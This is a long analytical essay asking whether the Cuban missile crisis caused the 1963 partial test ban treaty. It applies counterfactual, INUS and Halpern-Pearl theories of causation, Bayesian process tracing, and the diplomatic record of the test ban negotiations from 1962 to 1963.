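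But the crisis was only part of the reason Soviet-Chinese relations worsened. China's offensive against India began on 20 October, two days before Kennedy's speech, and would have strained the alliance even without missiles in Cuba. Beijing's grievance over Soviet policy toward India dated back to 1959, according to a Chinese account of April 1963 in the Wilson Center archive. The CIA analysts also believed that Moscow had already arranged the series of party congresses before the crisis, in order to attack Albania there, and had held back in September partly to avoid a fight with China while installing the missiles. If they were right, the Cuban venture first delayed the Soviet counterattack and then made it harsher. The analysts inferred this mostly from speeches and newspapers, but it counts against the idea that the two parties would have stayed on tolerable terms without Cuba.

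The Soviet rivalry with China may also have helped to cause the missile crisis. Fardella, citing the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, lists Soviet fear of losing Cuba to Chinese influence among the main reasons Khrushchev sent nuclear weapons there. If so, the rivalry contributed to the crisis and later, separately, to the treaty. The two events would then be connected even if the crisis did nothing to bring about the treaty.

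Khrushchev still hoped to preserve some unity with China in the winter after the crisis, and he called for an end to the public argument. In July 1963, at about the same time as the test ban negotiations, his delegates were still holding talks with a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping. According to an American analysis in the National Security Archive, Moscow did not argue publicly against a Chinese bomb until that August. The quarrel was therefore a motive for a test ban before the crisis, and the crisis strengthened it, but the documents do not show how much of its strength in July 1963 came from the crisis.

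| Candidate | Present before October 1962? | Strong enough alone? | Changed by the crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at fallout | Yes, from 1954 | No, but it favoured a three-environment ban | Probably little |
| Fear of more nuclear states | Yes | Enough for the American offer, not for Soviet acceptance | Perhaps sharpened |
| Low military price | Yes | No | No |
| End of the 1961-62 test series | No, tests were still under way | No | No sign of it |
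| Soviet worry about West Germany | Yes, from the 1950s | Unlikely | Little sign of it |
| Soviet quarrel with China | Yes, and worsening from August 1962 | Possibly, for Khrushchev's acceptance | Yes, made worse, by an unknown amount |

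## Can the crisis be a cause if the treaty would have come anyway?

On most theories of causation, the crisis can be a cause of the treaty even if the treaty would have come anyway, but whether it was one depends on how it related to the other pressures for a ban. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example of such a cause. Two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second holds his fire when he sees her pull the trigger. The first assassin caused the dictator's death, even though he would have died without her shot.

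The crisis may have led to the treaty when other pressures would have done so without it. The crisis and the other pressures may instead have acted together, each strong enough to produce the treaty alone. Or the crisis may have set off the other pressures. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a cause in some of these cases, so two people could accept the same history of 1963 and still differ over whether the crisis caused the treaty. The philosophers' theories concern single events, so they don't settle whether crises in general lead to treaties.

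### Where the but-for test fails

Lawyers use a but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Lewis's *Causation* (1973) builds a theory on the same idea by comparing possible worlds, or ways things might have gone. "Without the crisis there would have been no treaty" is true if some world with neither is more like ours than any world with the treaty but no crisis. To find the most similar world without the crisis, we normally keep history unchanged until just before it began, then make a small change that prevents it. So we keep the Western drafts of August 1962, Khrushchev's September letter and the quarrel with China as it stood in mid-October.

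If there would have been no treaty without the crisis, the treaty "causally depends" on the crisis, in Lewis's phrase, and the crisis is one of its causes. But Lewis denied that every cause must pass this test, because of cases like the assassins. The first assassin's taking aim is a cause of the death, but the death does not depend on it, since the second assassin would have fired otherwise. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces the outcome before a backup can.

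Lewis handled preemption by looking for an intermediate step. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already held his fire, so the death depends on the bullet. The bullet's flight in turn depends on the first assassin's taking aim. On Lewis's theory, one event causes another if a chain of such dependences leads from the first to the second.

For the test ban, we would need a story in which fear of war led Khrushchev to decide, in the winter of 1962-63, to settle for a limited ban, and the crisis also ended some other train of events that would have led him to the same treaty. The treaty would then depend on his decision, and his decision on the crisis. But the best-documented rival motive, the quarrel with China, was still going on in July 1963.

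Lewis's 1973 theory, which traces causation through chains of counterfactual dependence, fails in cases of late preemption, where a backup cause is still under way when the effect occurs. In an example from Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives a moment sooner and breaks it. The shattering does not depend on her throw, or on her rock in mid-flight, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. The theory therefore wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause.

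Overdetermination occurs when two or more causes are each enough to bring about the same outcome and none does so before the others, as when two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same time. Lewis declined to use such cases to test his theory because he had no firm opinion about what caused what. In his later lectures, *Causation as Influence* (2004), he called it obvious that the simplest counterfactual analysis breaks down.

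### A necessary part of a sufficient set

An older theory treats a cause as one part of a set of conditions. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie 1965) gives the example of a short circuit that sets a house on fire. Experts call the short circuit the cause, although an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire, and the short circuit would not have set the house on fire without flammable material nearby or with a good sprinkler overhead. It was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the fire. Mackie calls it an INUS condition, short for an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that was itself unnecessary but sufficient.

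The crisis could easily have been an INUS condition of the test ban, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that was itself unnecessary but sufficient. The crisis could not have produced a treaty without terms both sides could accept, but together with the August draft it may have been enough. The draft may also have been enough without the crisis, given the Soviet Union's quarrel with China and the end of its test series.

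But Mackie thinks that when we say one event caused another, we usually also imply that the event happened, that the rest of its set was in place, and that no complete set without it was in place. If the draft and the other pressures already made a complete set by July 1963, the crisis was redundant. He thinks people rightly hesitate to call such an event the cause, just as they hesitate to call either bullet from the firing squad the cause of death.

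He treats backups differently. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their gang would have sent someone else. Smith and Jones still caused the crime, because the gang would have used a replacement only if they had stayed at home, and they did not. In the same way, the crisis could have caused the treaty even if Khrushchev would otherwise have signed a year later for other reasons.

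Mackie also explains how historians can name different causes without disagreeing about the facts. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean "Why does he have it now, when he did not before?", and the answer may be radiation. It may also mean "Why did he get it, when other men exposed to the same radiation did not?", and then radiation cannot be the answer. If we ask why the governments agreed in July 1963 and not in September 1962, the draft treaty cannot explain the difference because it existed on both dates, but the crisis might. If we ask why a test ban followed the Cuban crisis but not the U-2 affair of 1960, danger is a poor answer and the draft is a better one. Anyone trying to predict the effect of another crisis needs to answer the question about 1960.

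### Depending on a cause and coming from it

Hall argues that "cause" covers two relations that usually go together. One is dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause. The other is production, where the cause helps bring about the effect through a connected series of events. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, although the shattering did not depend on it.

Dependence can also occur without production. In another of Hall's stories, Suzy is flying a bomber and Billy, hundreds of miles away, shoots down an enemy fighter that would have attacked her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no series of events connects the shot to the bombs. Hall calls this double prevention because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

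The end of the crisis may have helped the treaty, because Kennedy removed an obstacle to the Senate's consent by forcing the missiles out of Cuba. So if "no crisis" means that he tolerated the missiles, the treaty probably does depend on the crisis, even if the danger changed nobody's mind about testing.

This would be little credit, because the obstacle was the missiles Khrushchev himself had sent only weeks before, and without them there would have been nothing to remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking allowed him to keep walking, but it is odd to say that the boulder caused him to keep walking.

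People who credit the crisis usually mean something closer to production. They think the scare led Kennedy and Khrushchev to sign by changing what they wanted. To support that, they need evidence of the steps between the crisis and the treaty, which even a good argument about what would have happened without the crisis does not supply. Kistler (2025) concludes in *Metaphysics of Causation* that no existing theory fully reduces causation to something else, though several pick out useful concepts of cause. For the test ban, it seems best to ask separately whether the treaty depended on the crisis and whether the crisis helped produce it.

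### One model, three histories

A small model makes it easier to compare the theories. Let each letter be 1 if the following is true and 0 if it is not:

- C: the crisis happened.
- P: the other pressures were strong enough to bring Khrushchev to a limited ban.
- D: a draft was ready.
- T: the governments agreed on the treaty.

The treaty follows if there is a draft and at least one of the other two:

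T = D and (C or P)

The "or" in the formula is an assumption, and it makes it harder to count the crisis as a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could have started alone with one that needed both. If Khrushchev needed both a fright and a quarrel with China before he would sign, the formula should be "D and C and P", and the crisis passes the but-for test.

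Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl designed their definition of an actual cause for models like this. It works roughly as follows:

1. Write an equation for how each variable depends on the others.
2. Check that the supposed cause and the effect both happened.
3. Change the cause, if necessary while holding some other variables fixed, and see whether the effect disappears.
4. Remove from the cause anything that was not needed for step 3.

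The definition has three versions, which differ over step 3. The 2001 original and the 2005 update allow us to fix other variables at values they did not actually have, provided the effect still follows when the cause is present. Halpern's modified 2015 definition allows us to fix them only at their actual values.

**The other pressures are independent and simultaneous.** C, P and D are all 1. If we remove the crisis, T = 1 and (0 or 1), which is still 1, so the crisis fails the but-for test. The other pressures fail it too. Lewis's chains do not make the crisis a cause either, because P secures the treaty whichever step between the crisis and the treaty we remove. For Mackie, there are two complete sets, D with C and D with P, and each makes the other redundant. In Hall's terms, the treaty depends on neither the crisis nor the other pressures, but both produced it if both processes continued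 until the signing.

The older Halpern-Pearl definitions allow us to set P, the other pressures, to 0. The treaty then happens only if the crisis does, so the crisis is a cause. By the same reasoning, so are the other pressures. Halpern's modified definition doesn't allow this, because it lets us hold variables only at their actual values, and P was actually 1. With P at 1, we have to remove both the crisis and the other pressures to prevent the treaty, so the two together are a cause and the crisis is part of that cause.

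Setting P to 0 also assumes that the crisis would have worked in the same way without the other pressures, a risk that Woodward (2006) points out in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*. That assumption is safe for rocks but less safe for Khrushchev, who might have found a deal with Washington attractive after the crisis only because his alliance with Beijing was already failing.

**The other pressures are a later backup.** Now we need two more variables. Let F be 1 if fear of war brings Khrushchev round, and B be 1 if the other pressures do so later:

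F = C

B = P and not F

T = D and (F or B)

In the actual history F is 1, B is 0 and T is 1. If we remove the crisis, F becomes 0, B becomes 1, and the treaty still comes, so the but-for test fails again. Lewis's chain fails too, since removing F alone also sets B to 1. The chain would succeed if the crisis had directly switched off the backup, so that B = (P and not C). Removing F would then leave B at 0, and there would be no treaty.

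The crisis counts as a cause under the other theories. For Mackie, the backup's set of conditions was incomplete, because it required that fear had not already brought about the treaty. For Hall, the crisis produced the treaty even though the treaty did not depend on it. The crisis is also a cause under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions, because there is no treaty if B is held at its actual value of 0 and C is removed. The other pressures are not a cause under any of the three.

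**If the crisis causes the other pressures**, P is no longer independent, and the model has P = C. Removing the crisis then removes P too, so T becomes 0. The crisis passes the but-for test, and Halpern proves that anything that passes it is a cause under all three definitions. In Mackie's cricketing example, an injured wicket-keeper cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either alone would have lost the match, but the injury led to both, so it caused the defeat.

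Under Halpern's modified definition, P, the quarrel with China, is surprisingly not even part of a cause. If we remove P and leave the crisis in place, the treaty still comes, because the crisis can also work directly. But if Khrushchev signed mainly to isolate Beijing, the formula is wrong, because the crisis had no direct effect of its own. The formula should then be T = D and P, with P = C, and both the crisis and the quarrel pass the but-for test.

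| Was the crisis a cause? | Other pressures simultaneous | Other pressures a later backup | Other pressures caused by the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No | Yes |
| Lewis, 1973 | No, though he set such cases aside | Only if the crisis switched off the backup early | Yes |
| Mackie | Redundant, so we should hesitate | Yes | Yes |
| Hall: dependence | No | No | Yes |
| Hall: production | Yes, along with the other pressures | Yes | Yes, if connected steps lead to the signing |
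| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Yes, along with the other pressures | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern, 2015 | Part of a cause | Yes | Yes |

The draft does better than the crisis on the but-for test, because removing D stops the treaty in all three histories. The formula guarantees this result, however. Without the August text, capable diplomats could have written five short articles in a few days, but they could not have agreed so quickly to set aside inspection and leave underground tests legal. If D stands for a shared understanding of those terms, it is reasonable to treat it as necessary, at least for a treaty in 1963.

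The same combinations of C, P and D lead to a treaty in both the simultaneous and backup histories, so we could not tell the two apart even if we knew for certain what would have happened without the crisis. They differ only in how Khrushchev actually came to agree, so we need evidence about that.

A careless modeller can also get the answer he wants through his choice of variables. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. Adding a variable for "match without lightning" makes lightning the only cause, while adding one for "lightning without match" instead does the same for the match. Similarly, a historian who traces the route from the crisis to the treaty in detail, and treats everything else as a fallback, has already decided that the crisis caused the treaty. Each added variable should correspond to something the historian can look for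 in the record.

The real P also varied in degree. The quarrel with China began before the crisis and got worse during it. Suppose the crisis raised P from 1 in mid-October 1962 to 2 by July 1963. The treaty needed the crisis if Khrushchev would sign only at level 2, but not if level 1 was enough. The documents on the quarrel do not show how much pressure he needed.

All of this assumes the conditions settle the outcome. If they only make it more or less likely, the crisis could count as a cause because the treaty would have been much less likely without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this extension of the 1973 theory and a problem with it, which is that an event can make an outcome more likely without causing it. Billy's throw makes the bottle more likely to break, but Suzy's rock breaks it. Similarly, the crisis could have made a treaty much more likely even if the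 other pressures brought Khrushchev to sign.

### Does it help to describe the treaty more exactly?

The crisis always passes the but-for test if the effect is described as "the treaty signed on 5 August 1963 in these words". Without the crisis, a test ban might still have been signed, but almost certainly not with the same text on the same day.

The reply relies on a real ambiguity in "the 1963 test ban", which can mean the particular signing that took place or any agreement that would have fitted the description. Lewis makes a similar distinction about the death of Socrates. If Socrates had fled Athens and a lion had eaten him, he would still have died, but it would have been a different death from the one he actually died.

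But on this view, almost anything becomes a cause. If a cold had kept Averell Harriman in bed for a day in July 1963, the ministers might have signed the treaty on 6 August instead of 5 August, and the cold would have counted as one of its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poison that works more slowly on a full stomach. The victim's dinner affects when and how he dies, so it counts as a cause of his death.

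Hall thinks that philosophers have made too much of such cases. In one of them, heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and it burns in June instead. The June fire needed a forest, and the forest was still there partly because of the rain. So perhaps the rain belongs on a complete list of the fire's causes, however minor, even if it sounds absurd to say that the rain caused the fire. That may be a good defence of the theory, but it is a poor defence of the claim that the crisis caused the treaty, because the crisis would then be a cause in the same sense as Harriman's good health.

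We can also miss real causes when we describe the outcome exactly. Hall credits the philosopher Stephen Yablo with a story in which Billy throws a computer-guided rock, programmed to make the bottle break exactly when and how it does. Suzy's ordinary rock breaks the bottle, so Billy's isn't needed. Her throw was a cause, but without it every detail of the shattering would have been the same. The equivalent for the test ban would be a British plan to get the same text signed on the same day whatever happened in Cuba. Even then, the crisis could have been what persuaded Khrushchev.

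In Lewis's later theory, a more careful version of the same idea, one event influences another if a range of small changes to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second happened. A longer or bloodier crisis would probably have led to a different treaty, or none. But a milder quarrel with China might also have changed the treaty, so we can't use influence to decide whether to credit the crisis or the quarrel.

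It helps to say what we are comparing the treaty with. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Schaffer, treat every causal claim as a comparison, in which one event rather than another caused one outcome rather than another. The crisis might explain why the governments signed a three-environment ban rather than nothing by the end of 1963, or why Khrushchev signed without an underground moratorium rather than with one. Or it might have caused only the date, by leading them to sign in August rather than the following spring. The description of the treaty should include its scope, the absence of inspectors and a moratorium, and the year, because people argue about those. It can leave out the exact wording and the day of the month.

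### How easily could the link have failed?

A real cause may have worked only because the circumstances happened to be right. Woodward calls a causal claim insensitive if it would still hold in many other circumstances, and sensitive if it would not. The claim that a rock broke a bottle is usually insensitive, because a rock that hits a bottle squarely will usually break it, whatever the time of day or the colour of the thrower's shirt. An example of a sensitive claim is that a bottle broke because Suzy scratched her nose, when Billy had promised to throw a rock at it if she did. The breakage depends on the scratch, but only because of Billy's unusual promise.

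In the model, there are four possible backgrounds to the crisis:

| Background | With the crisis | Without the crisis | Does the treaty depend on the crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and other pressures | Treaty | Treaty | No |
| Draft, no other pressures | Treaty | No treaty | Yes |
| Other pressures, no draft | No treaty | No treaty | No |
| Neither | No treaty | No treaty | No |

The treaty depends on the crisis in only one of the four cases, where there is a draft but the other pressures are too weak to produce a treaty without the crisis. Dependence here means that there will be a treaty if there is a crisis, and no treaty if there isn't. The first part is false whenever there is no draft, and the second is false when there is a draft and the other pressures are strong enough.

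Woodward argues that people generally care more about whether a cause would still have produced its effect in slightly different conditions than about whether the effect could have happened without it. We do not much mind, for example, that a bottle could have broken in some other way. If he is right, the possibility that the crisis would have achieved nothing without a draft treaty is a worse problem for the claim that it caused the treaty than the possibility that the treaty would have come anyway, though debates about the treaty usually concentrate on the second.

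The real circumstances could have differed in more ways than the model includes. If Kennedy had answered the loss of the U-2 over Cuba with air strikes, the two governments would hardly have signed a test ban nine months later. If the Soviet test series had still had a year to run, Khrushchev's generals would have had more reason to object. The earlier U-2 affair and the Berlin crisis had not brought a ban any closer. This suggests that if the Cuban crisis did lead to the treaty, the link was sensitive, more like the example of the scratched nose than that of the rock.

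Woodward does not claim that a sensitive cause is not a cause. He writes that some people will deny that such a link is causal, and others will accept it but find it misleading without further explanation. That explanation usually consists of smaller, less sensitive links. Suzy's scratch makes sense as a cause once we know about the promise, because people mostly keep promises and rocks mostly break bottles.

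For the test ban, the causal chain would be that the danger in October changed what Khrushchev wanted or feared, that this led him to drop his demand for a moratorium on underground tests, and that dropping it led to his signature. The last step is well supported, because Washington and London had been offering a ban without a moratorium since August 1962. The connection between the danger and his decision to drop that demand is the weak part of the chain.

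## Does the record from October 1962 to July 1963 show the crisis at work?

The clearest sign that the crisis influenced the test ban talks is a letter Khrushchev sent Kennedy in December 1962. He wrote that the end of the Cuban confrontation had made a test ban easier to settle, and he offered to allow inspections, which he had refused for a year. But he made the offer to get a comprehensive ban. The two governments could not agree on terms, and he withdrew the offer in July 1963. There is much less evidence that fear of war led him to accept the final treaty, which left underground tests legal.

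Two explanations compete for his decision to give up the underground moratorium:

- **The crisis explanation.** The danger of October made him want an agreement with Washington badly enough to drop the demand.
- **The rival explanation.** He dropped it because talks on a comprehensive ban had failed, his generals had finished a long test series and he wanted to isolate China. The scare made no difference.

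This comparison is about fear, so if the crisis also helped by worsening the quarrel with China, that effect counts toward the rival explanation. Even if the evidence clearly favored the crisis explanation, it would not show whether Khrushchev would have given way later without the crisis.

### Four kinds of clue

Political scientists use the name process tracing for testing a causal claim within a single case, by looking for the traces that each explanation predicts. Stephen Van Evera, in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), sorted such clues by two questions. How confidently does the explanation predict the clue? And how surprising would the clue be if the explanation were false? The answers give four tests, which Andrew Bennett and David Collier later restated in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. A murder inquiry illustrates them:

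- Straw in the wind: the suspect had quarrelled with the victim. This makes guilt a little more likely and settles nothing.
- Hoop: the suspect was in town that day. If he was not, he is innocent. If he was, so were thousands of others.
- Smoking gun: a witness saw him holding a smoking gun just after the shot. That nearly convicts him, but the lack of such a witness hardly clears him.
- Doubly decisive: a camera filmed the killer's face. The film convicts one suspect and clears the rest.

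The crisis explanation passes a hoop test because Khrushchev's September 1962 letter still insisted on a moratorium. If he had dropped that demand before October, the crisis could not explain why he dropped it. Passing adds little support, since the rival explanation also puts the change in 1963. A smoking gun would be a record of Khrushchev telling his colleagues in the winter of 1962–63 that, after Cuba, the moratorium was no longer worth holding out for.

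### Putting numbers on a clue

The four tests differ only in degree, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to measure the degree. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence cannot tell them apart. With invented probabilities, the four tests look like this:

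| Test | Chance of the clue if guilty | Chance if innocent | Multiply the odds of guilt by, if found | If looked for and missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 | 0.05 |

Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, explain how to do this step by step in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), using a Chilean tax reform as their example. The researcher imagines a world where each explanation in turn is true and judges how surprising the evidence would be there. In *Mixing Methods* (2015), Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs use the same rule to combine clues from inside a case with comparisons across many cases. They call a case "destined" if the outcome would have happened with or without the supposed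 cause. Sceptics about the Cuban crisis's role believe the test ban was such a case.

The obvious criticism is that nobody knows these probabilities. Fairfield and Charman accept that historical evidence does not fix them, and think the method is most useful for showing where two scholars disagree. In *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2021), Sherry Zaks argues that the method, as scholars now practise it, can add more bias than it removes. One of her concerns is that Bayes' rule in this form compares explanations that exclude each other, while historical causes often work together. Khrushchev, for example, could have been both frightened of war and angry with Beijing. A careful user can avoid this problem by defining explanations that do not overlap, such as the two above, in which fear either made a difference or did not. But anyone choosing ratios for 1963 also already knows the outcome, and careful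 definitions do not correct for that.

### The messages of October and the letter of December

When Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October, he also wrote that he would like to "continue the exchange of views" on banning nuclear weapons and on general disarmament. Kennedy replied the same day that "perhaps now, as we step back from danger," they could make real progress. He gave priority to the issue of the spread of nuclear weapons and to "the great effort for a nuclear test ban". The State Department prints the two passages together.

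The messages are only weak evidence that the crisis led to the test ban. Frightened leaders would write like this, but so would leaders who had been exchanging letters about a test ban three weeks earlier, had talks due to resume on 12 November and wanted to end a confrontation on a hopeful note. Kennedy, who singled out the test ban in this exchange, had been ready to sign one since August.

Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy of 19 December is better evidence. Five days before writing it, he had spent more than three hours with Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor and campaigner against nuclear tests, who carried a message from Kennedy. Wittner's *Looking Back* reports that Khrushchev told Cousins the two governments should move "right away" to a treaty. In the letter, he wrote that with the Cuban confrontation over, they could settle "a far simpler question", the ending of nuclear tests.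 He warned of thermonuclear catastrophe and offered two or three inspections a year. A note to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) quotes these passages.

If the crisis led to the test ban, we would expect a letter much like this one, offering a concession soon after the danger and citing Cuba as a reason. But Khrushchev had other reasons to make the same concession. The Soviet Union had proposed three inspections in August 1960 and withdrawn the proposal in November 1961, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*, so he was returning to an old offer. He also believed that the Americans had asked for roughly that number.

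That belief came from a conversation on 30 October, two days after the crisis ended, between Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, and Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets understood Dean to have said that two to four inspections a year would be enough. According to the Office of the Historian, Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. Tubby's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1* relays a statement by William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, that a Soviet official had repeated the higher figure back at the time. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, may have added to the confusion. Rusk's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records that Yuri Zhukov, the Pravda editor, told Cousins that Wiesner had also spoken of two or three.

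Soviet diplomats gave this kind of reason in January. Semyon Tsarapkin explained the offer as good will and as an attempt to help Kennedy with his "internal difficulties", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*. Nine days later his colleague Nikolai Fedorenko told the Americans that they had promised to remove every other difficulty if Moscow accepted the principle of inspection. He cited a Kennedy press conference of 1 August 1962, almost three months before the crisis. His long statement, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 31, among U.S.S.R., U.K. and U.S. Interlocutors*, does not mention Cuba. The omission is weak evidence, because diplomats trying to hold the other side to its word would be unlikely to dwell on their own fright.

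### The deadlock over numbers

Kennedy answered on 28 December. He welcomed the principle of inspection, corrected the number of inspections and asked for more automatic seismic stations in the parts of the Soviet Union with the most earthquakes. At dinner that day the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, was optimistic. He told Averell Harriman that the two sides now differed only over how many inspections to allow, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman*.

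The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. On 7 January Khrushchev moved two of his three proposed stations to suit Kennedy, but said he still thought inspection unnecessary and had accepted it only to get an agreement. Negotiators met ten times between 14 and 31 January. The Americans wanted to discuss how inspections would work before settling the number, and the Soviets wanted the number first. Foster asked for at least seven automatic stations on Soviet soil, and Fedorenko complained that the area open to each inspection had grown from 200 to 500 square kilometres to 700 to 800. Then Fedorenko broke off the talks. The State Department notes that American officials saw this as a tactic to get other countries to press Washington, and thought Moscow still wanted a treaty.

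By April the Soviet Union was offering three inspections and the United States wanted seven. Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev in a joint letter that such a difference "should not be impossible to resolve" (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). They suggested spreading the quota over several years so that inspectors could use it more flexibly, and offered to send senior envoys to Moscow. Privately, Kennedy would have considered six inspections or even five, according to Burr and Montford. James Goodby, who worked on the American drafts, told ADST that most of his colleagues doubted they could go as low as three, because the Senate would not ratify such a treaty.

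A scare strong enough to overturn policy should have helped the two governments close a gap of four inspections a year. The dispute over inspections was older than the crisis, and the rival explanation predicts that it would continue. But the deadlock is only mild evidence against the crisis explanation, because both leaders needed support at home. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Wittner writes that Khrushchev had already asked his colleagues for permission to offer three inspections, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more.

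The American figure fell from between twelve and twenty to eight or ten, and then to seven. Most of that fall came before the crisis and so was not an effect of it. In August 1962 the British delegate had already said that the number in dispute was about ten at most.

### What did Khrushchev refuse until the spring?

Burr and Montford write that Khrushchev rejected a limited ban "out of hand" until the late spring of 1963, but his letter of September 1962 had offered to sign one. Both statements are true, because his offer depended on a moratorium on underground tests, which the Western version did not include. During the winter he had little reason to bring up even his own version, since he thought a comprehensive ban was close.

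Khrushchev later blurred the difference. In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963, he offered to sign a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and added, "We have made this proposal before". He blamed the West for blocking it by demanding large-scale inspection. He did not mention his own condition, and the Western draft of August 1962, which covered the same three environments, had not called for any inspection.

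The delay is the strongest evidence against the crisis explanation. Fear of war should have been greatest in November and December, but the concession Khrushchev made then was on inspection. He took another six months to give way on underground tests. The rival explanation predicts this delay, because Khrushchev would first have had to see the comprehensive talks fail. A defender of the crisis explanation can answer that fear made him want some treaty, so he tried for the one he preferred and then took what was left. This answer is plausible enough to weaken the objection.

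### June 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy said that total war made no sense in the nuclear age and asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced talks in Moscow on a comprehensive test ban and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. He also said that nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that leave an adversary to choose between humiliating retreat and nuclear war. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, Allison (2022) interprets that line as the main lesson Kennedy took from Cuba, which seems the most plausible reading.

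The speech had other sources too. Cousins saw Khrushchev again in April, found him angry about the inspection numbers, and came home urging Kennedy to make a dramatic appeal for peace. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, worked from a draft by Cousins. The promise on atmospheric tests also had a practical motive. An American official who signed himself W.Y.S. reconstructed these weeks in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, and wrote that Washington expected a new Soviet test series soon and would not be ready for its own until the summer of 1964.

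Wittner calls the speech the catalyst for the treaty, but Khrushchev had agreed to receive the envoys before Kennedy gave it. According to the State Department, Khrushchev told Harriman on 26 July that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. The speech is also mainly evidence about Kennedy, who needed no persuading to sign a three-environment ban.

A more important clue is the W.Y.S. memorandum's account of a meeting on 13 June, when American officials planned for the Moscow talks. Harriman was gloomy, and others doubted that a partial ban was worth having. Llewellyn Thompson, the former ambassador to Moscow, raised the idea of a partial ban. He and Secretary of State Rusk had apparently already discussed it with Dobrynin, telling him that a ban on atmospheric tests would help the Soviet Union catch up in tactical weapons. There was also an idea for a "tacit understanding"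 under which the United States would hold back from underground tests unless it decided that the Soviets were overdoing theirs. Two records that W.Y.S. had seen differed on whether Thompson had already put this to the Soviets or only could do so.

If Thompson did say it, Khrushchev had been offered something close to the underground moratorium he had wanted since September, in a form Kennedy would not have to defend before the Senate. Khrushchev could then have dropped the written demand without giving up much. According to the same memorandum, he mentioned a partial ban to the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak about 14 June, more than two weeks before he offered one in public.

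### July 1963

In East Berlin, Khrushchev said he was making the offer because the West was obstructing a ban on all tests. That is the reason the rival explanation predicts, but he might have given it even if that explanation is wrong, since it put the blame on Washington.

Khrushchev met Harriman and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, on 15 July and immediately withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. He called the question "outdated" and said he would not accept even one. He was ready to sign a three-environment ban, which needed no inspections. Harriman also reported him saying that there had already been enough tests and that it was hardly necessary to continue them. This directly supports the view that the finished test series had made a ban easier to accept. Khrushchev also spoke about nuclear annihilation at the meeting, but he had preached peaceful coexistence for years, so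 we would expect this under either explanation.

Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, remembered another sign that the comprehensive ban was dead. When the Americans telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, the experts on underground tests, nobody answered (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*).

The negotiators settled the rest quickly. The next day Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted several Western clauses unchanged, Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*. Gromyko objected to allowing peaceful explosions and to a right of withdrawal. The Americans gave up the first in exchange for the second, and the negotiators initialled the text on 25 July.

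Khrushchev's December letter is weaker evidence that the crisis led to the treaty because he withdrew the inspection offer before the treaty was signed. That offer was the only concession he had linked to Cuba, and the treaty did not need it.

### What the participants said later

Glenn Seaborg took part in the administration's debates over the ban as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested American nuclear weapons. His *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban* (1981) describes trust between the two leaders growing gradually, beginning with the peaceful end of the crisis. Cousins remembered the crisis as a turning point that gave both men a "blazing awareness" of what nuclear war would mean, according to the Boston broadcaster GBH, which interviewed him. Goodby, in interviews that began in 1990, called it "the usual speculation" that coming so close to nuclear war had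 changed them, and added that there was clearly a lot to it.

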